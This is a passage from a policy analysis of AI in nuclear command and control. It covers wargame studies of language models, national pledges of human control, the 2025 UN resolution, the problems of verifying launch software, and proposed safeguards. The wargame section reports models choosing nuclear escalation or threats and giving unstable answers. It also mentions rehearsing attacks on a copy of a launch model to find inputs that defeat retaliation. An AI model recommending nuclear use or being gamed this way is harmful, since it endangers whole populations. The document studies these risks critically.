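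Even the differences between models are unreliable. Each model played a side 14 times. Claude's 86% is 12 of those and GPT-5.2's 64% is nine, a gap that could easily be chance. The ranking also did not hold in the benchmark. Claude crossed the nuclear threshold most often in the tournament, but a slightly later version was the only model in the benchmark that never recommended nuclear use.

Payne's boldest conclusion is that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compare the models with people playing the same game, so they can't show that models differ from people in this respect. In an earlier wargame, human teams given a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons up to 21% of the time, but they faced a different crisis under different rules. Jensen and colleagues interpret their own results as consistent with a taboo on using nuclear weapons, combined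 with a readiness to threaten. That interpretation seems closer to the evidence, though it too may depend on the options offered.

To check how the menu affected answers, the researchers added "None of the above" in a small sample and asked the model for its own proposal. Models took this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects they made 40 proposals, which mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element. The menu mattered more in arms control, where models rejected both choices in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. The high rates of refusing arms control are therefore partly due to the question allowing only yes or no.

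All of these results apply to particular model versions. The three studies used Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and a military customer would probably run a newer model and add its own instructions, documents and tools. Small changes in the set-up can produce large changes in the answer, and this finding is the most likely to hold for newer models because it appears in all three studies and in the 2024 research.

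### Advice is not launch authority

In the benchmark and Touchent's experiment, models make recommendations, which is closer to the jobs officials describe for AI than Payne's game is. But none of the three studies measured how a recommendation affects the person who receives it. An official might ignore a stray nuclear threat on a list of options, or might start to regard it as normal. To find out, researchers would need to have people make the decision with and without the model, and also measure automation bias.

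A staff using such a model could reduce the instability by asking the same question many times, changing the order of the options, and reporting the spread of answers instead of one answer. Jensen and colleagues recommend similar steps to evaluators. An attack would leave little time for this, so the staff would need to do it in advance, on the exact system they planned to use.

None of these studies tests whether a model can judge if an attack is real and then decide whether to fire, as an automated launch system would have to. The closest case is Payne's first-strike scenario, in which the models receive intelligence that the enemy is about to attack. Claude wrote on the first turn that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to avoid, and it pulled its forces back. In another game, Gemini launched everything by turn four. Two games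 are too few to show how often either model would treat a false report as true.

The instability would still be a serious defect in such a system. A program that gives different answers to the same question will sometimes either launch when it should not or fail to launch when it should. Designers could make a model give the same answer to identical inputs, but rewording a warning message without changing its meaning might still change the answer.

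A language model would also make a poor commitment device. The case for automating retaliation depends on the machine not weighing the consequences, but these models write about them at length and sometimes hold back because of them. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear power and lost every game against another model, because its opponents expected restraint. A rival with a copy of the launch model could rehearse an attack thousands of times to find a version that the model would not retaliate against. A state that wanted its retaliation to be certain would do better with a few fixed rules.

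## Promises of human control and whether they can be checked

What a promise of human control rules out depends on its exact words. A government could promise to keep AI out of the launch decision, for example, and still automate that decision with a few fixed rules. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in support of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), which describes a "broad but loose consensus".

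### What the words cover

Several of the statements come from papers that governments submitted to conferences reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

| Statement | Key words | Launch decision | Information behind it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Implied | Yes | Yes |
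| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Assumed | Not in this clause | Yes |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Implied | No | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | No | Unclear |
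| US report to the 2026 NPT conference | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Implied | Unclear | Unclear |
| French report to the same conference | Refers to the 2022 promise | Implied | Yes | Yes |

The joint American, British and French promise is the broadest, because "informing" a decision includes sensors, intelligence and advice. But the three governments did not define which actions are "critical" or how much "human control and involvement" the promise requires. Admiral Correll of STRATCOM told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret vast data streams (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Having an officer read only a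 program's summary of that data might count as enough human involvement under the promise's wording.

The United States has since shortened its own promise of human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the 2026 report leaves those words out. Read literally, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the chain might satisfy the 2026 wording. The words may have been cut only for brevity.

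The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that the State Department's Paul Dean had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi said he would not call the result an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The statement also leaves open when the human has to decide. A president who switched on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could claim to have made the decision personally, even though software would later judge whether an attack was real.

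Section 1638 deals with part of this problem. It calls for human action in carrying out the president's decisions, so a machine that fired on instructions given in advance would violate it. Vaddi thinks it goes further than the other promises and would keep each commander who executes an order in the loop. But it is a statement of policy about what AI "should not compromise", so it might not apply to a launch system built from a timer and a radio receiver.

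China's white paper calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", which would not rule out an automatic launch that its leaders had authorised beforehand. Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for humans is compatible with Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because that system included duty officers in a bunker. Russia has also opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, correctly objecting that international law does not clearly define it, but has not offered a clearer phrase.

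India's wording has become narrower. In February 2026 its foreign secretary said that decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will" remain under human control, which could include decisions about alert levels and deployment. In October an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that the decision to use the weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, but its statement does not describe how it controls its own weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no promise from Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, or from North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike.

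Former American officials also disagree with the plain wording of the promises on whether human control would continue after the first nuclear launch. McGuire expects that "all bets are off" by then and that AI might make some later decisions to use the weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear warfighting once an all-out war has begun, when speed in destroying the enemy's remaining weapons matters most. Ford, who ran arms control at the State Department in 2020, admits that this would hardly fit the Biden–Xi statement. Autonomous warfighting of this kind would also require a person or program to recognise correctly that an all-out war had begun.

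### The General Assembly vote

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly (2025) demanded on 1 December 2025 that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated the weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and to explain how they would put this into practice. It also urged them to share information voluntarily with international forums, as far as national security allowed. Mexico proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter on UN disarmament talks.

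The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it. The resolution is not legally binding.

In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They repeated their own promise of human control in the same statement. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not for warning or communications. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the issue among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems, not other dangers from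 AI, and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

RSIS infers that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible, since the resolution asks the United States, Britain and France for little that they had not already promised, apart from publishing how they keep the promise. The United States had also become more hostile to international rules on AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI that autumn, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Britain and France were not among the five states that opposed the broader text in committee, so they seem to have objected to the nuclear one specifically.

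Some supporters did not want the resolution to legitimise nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote was not a licence to use them or threaten their use. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend their conference.

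### Why inspectors would struggle

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, suggests that the five NPT nuclear powers freeze the number of long-range launchers they have, partly because their intelligence services could check this from a distance. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 of these launchers. Missile silos take a long time to build and are visible from space. Launch software is harder to check because a state could delete it before an inspection and restore it from a copy an hour later.

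Inspectors could check whether a program matches an approved copy without reading the code. They would run both through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and compare the strings. Changing even one letter of a file almost certainly changes its string. But a match would show only what was on one computer during the visit, and the host would probably insist that inspectors use its equipment. If the program were a machine-learning model, then even with an exact copy, inspectors could not know how it would respond to every possible input.

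Small violations also matter more with software than with missiles. A single forbidden program could be enough to fire the weapons, whereas a single hidden missile would hardly change the balance between arsenals of several hundred. Yet inspectors are less likely to find a small violation than a large one. Suppose a command network has 250 systems and inspectors examine 25 of them at random (the numbers are invented). If ten systems contain a forbidden program, the inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of examining at least one of them. If only one system contains it, the chance is 10%, and they would still have to recognise the program.

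More thorough inspections would expose the network's weak points, so an honest state has almost as much reason to refuse access as a dishonest one. Some states may also want rivals to suspect that their retaliation is automatic, whether or not it is. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's weapons.

Inspectors with complete access to the software might confirm that a launch requires an officer to press a button. But human control also depends on whether that officer would have the time, evidence and freedom to refuse, which they could not confirm from the software.

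### Watching people and hardware

Outsiders can often see whether crews still staff the missile fields, whether officers take part in launch exercises, and which systems a government asks its legislature to fund. They cannot use these signs to rule out a hidden automatic mode, but a state would find it hard to conceal the withdrawal of crews from its missile fields.

Storing warheads away from their missiles would be stronger evidence of human control, since no program could launch the warheads until people had put them back on the missiles. Satellites might detect convoys moving the warheads, but not what was inside the vehicles. But the state could not retaliate quickly, and an attacker might destroy the storage sites first. India has also proposed de-targeting, or removing target coordinates from missiles' computers. This would be far harder to verify, because crews could reload the coordinates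 without visible activity.

A country's own auditors can examine systems that it would never show to foreigners. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Congress's auditors published criticisms of NORAD's computers. A similar office could report every year which steps still required a person. Rivals would have some reason to believe the office's criticism, though they might dismiss its praise. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

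Rivals may not believe a pledge they cannot verify, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Ford calls that promise less and less credible, citing 2004 guidance to China's missile forces that discussed using nuclear coercion if a conventional war went very badly. In a crisis, an American planner who agrees with him would probably not rely on a Chinese promise of human control either.

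### Safeguards that would give the promise content

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden functions | Software acts without human approval | Slower action; no automatic retaliation |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults nobody has looked for | Very little, unless the findings leak |
| Testing standards | Unreliable models and overtrusting operators | Useful tools arrive later |
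| Independent warning channels | One fault appears on every screen | Missed attacks, if both channels must agree |
| Longer decision times | Hasty approval | More forces at risk while leaders wait |
| Ending launch on warning | A launch on a false alarm | Missiles in silos may be lost |
| Crisis hotlines | An accident that looks like an attack | An attacker could use a call to stall |

Kimball's list of forbidden functions would keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems, so a person would have to carry information between them. If a state applied this restriction to all warning software, it would also cover software that follows fixed rules, and nobody would have to define AI. The separation would add a short delay and prevent a machine from retaliating after the leaders were dead. A state with well-hidden submarines could accept that more easily than one that expected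 to lose its whole force within minutes.

He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, in peacetime planning and during a war. The case for this ban is weaker. Ford thinks the president's prepared options are limited, and that staff could do little in a few minutes to help a president who wanted to spare some targets and add others. A good program could show the military effects and civilian deaths that each change would cause. Its advice might be worse than what experienced staff could produce in several days, but a president facing an attack would not have that long. Ford is right to compare the program with what a president has now. That comparison is a reason to test the program alongside human planners, but it does not show that the program would do better.

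Fail-safe reviews are broad, independent and regular examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident or without authority. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to cover AI in these reviews. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system mostly behaved as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI. A review team would also need both nuclear operators and people who build the most advanced AI models, because each group tends to know little about the other's work.

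A review could have found the connection that let test data onto NORAD's live screens in 1979, if its members had thought to look for one. Such a review requires no agreement with a rival and no change to nuclear forces, but a government can ignore the findings and keep them secret.

Testing standards would set the level of performance a program had to reach before anyone connected it to the command network. The Federation's memo proposes red-teaming, which means simulating attacks on both the software and its operators. Five government bodies would write the standard, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. But STRATCOM would also be the customer, and might be reluctant to fail a tool it wanted. An outside tester would reduce that risk. Every important software update would also need new tests, which would delay security fixes as well as new features.

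Independent warning channels guard against errors that testing missed. A state could keep two channels separate by allowing learned models in one and only fixed rules in the other, with different staff and no shared software. An officer could then compare their warnings, as officers at Strategic Air Command did in 1980. The state would have to pay for both channels, and an enemy might still deceive the sensors in both.

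Separate channels are of little use to a president who has to decide before information arrives from the slower one. Leaders can wait longer only if their forces and command posts can survive in the meantime. Making them survivable is expensive, but it also makes a first strike less attractive.

Ending launch on warning would give leaders the most time to decide. The risk to a state depends on how much of its force would survive an attack, so the United States could accept the change more easily than a smaller power that relied on silos. The change would also assure an attacker that silo missiles would not be launched before its weapons landed. Kimball proposes combining a move away from prompt retaliation with a declaration that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. This might ease a rival's fear of a first strike, but it would weaken any promise to use nuclear weapons to defend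 an ally against a conventional invasion.

A crisis hotline helps when one side has made a mistake and can explain it. If a missile launches by accident, its owner can call the target's leaders and tell them where it is heading and that no others are coming. An attacker might make the same call to delay retaliation. If every state that had an accident called, and half of all attackers did too, a call would only double the odds that the missile was an accident. Details that radar can confirm would make the caller's account more believable. The target's leaders must also be able to stop their own forces, so a hotline cannot prevent retaliation by an automated launch system with no override.

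### A promise that costs nothing?

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are the last people likely to hand a computer their power to start a nuclear war. McGuire's account of the American promise supports this view. When McGuire proposed the promise at the White House in 2021, Defense Department officials thought it was weird and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks it got into the 2022 review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

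The objection is mostly right about the United States at present, but Perimeter, the North Korean law and Lowther and McGiffin's proposal show that the idea does attract some people. A promise is also easiest to obtain before anyone wants to break it. The Trump administration kept the commitment in its 2026 report, and a Pentagon spokesman said during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic that the policy had not changed. Officials who oppose a future automated system could cite this record, but it offers limited protection. The nuclear promise was in the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 but was dropped before publication.

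Ford's more serious criticism is that the promises address the wrong danger. He worries more about AI in conventional war, where a program might target an enemy command post to help win a battle without identifying that the post also controls nuclear weapons. The enemy might then fire its nuclear missiles for fear of losing them, even if humans made every launch decision on both sides. A rule against striking such posts without approval from senior leaders would address this danger more directly, though it would slow the campaign and might encourage the enemy to put ordinary headquarters beside nuclear ones.

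### Useful tools and cheating

McGuire considers "no AI in NC3" a profoundly wrong reading of the promise. He expects AI to improve warning and detection a great deal, and wants the firm limit to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A broad ban could rule out programs that spot a failed sensor or an intruder in the network. A list of banned functions avoids much of this problem if it names specific connections and powers, such as sending a launch order, rather than banning a whole technology.

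Whether limits would favour cheats also depends on which function is limited. Suppose two states agree not to automate launch, and one secretly keeps an automated system. The secret system would not add to deterrence, nor would it weaken the honest state's missiles or communication links. It would put the honest state in more danger from the cheat's mistakes, but the honest state could not reduce that danger by building its own system.

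A state can keep a person between its warning computers and its missiles without verifying that its rivals do the same, because the main benefit is protection from its own false alarms. States have good reason to demand verification before they give up AI that defends communication networks or software that finds hidden submarines, but they are unlikely to get it. A rival that broke a ban on AI network defense could have better-protected links, and might learn to break into those of a state that complied. Breaking a ban on submarine-finding software would also give a rival an advantage.
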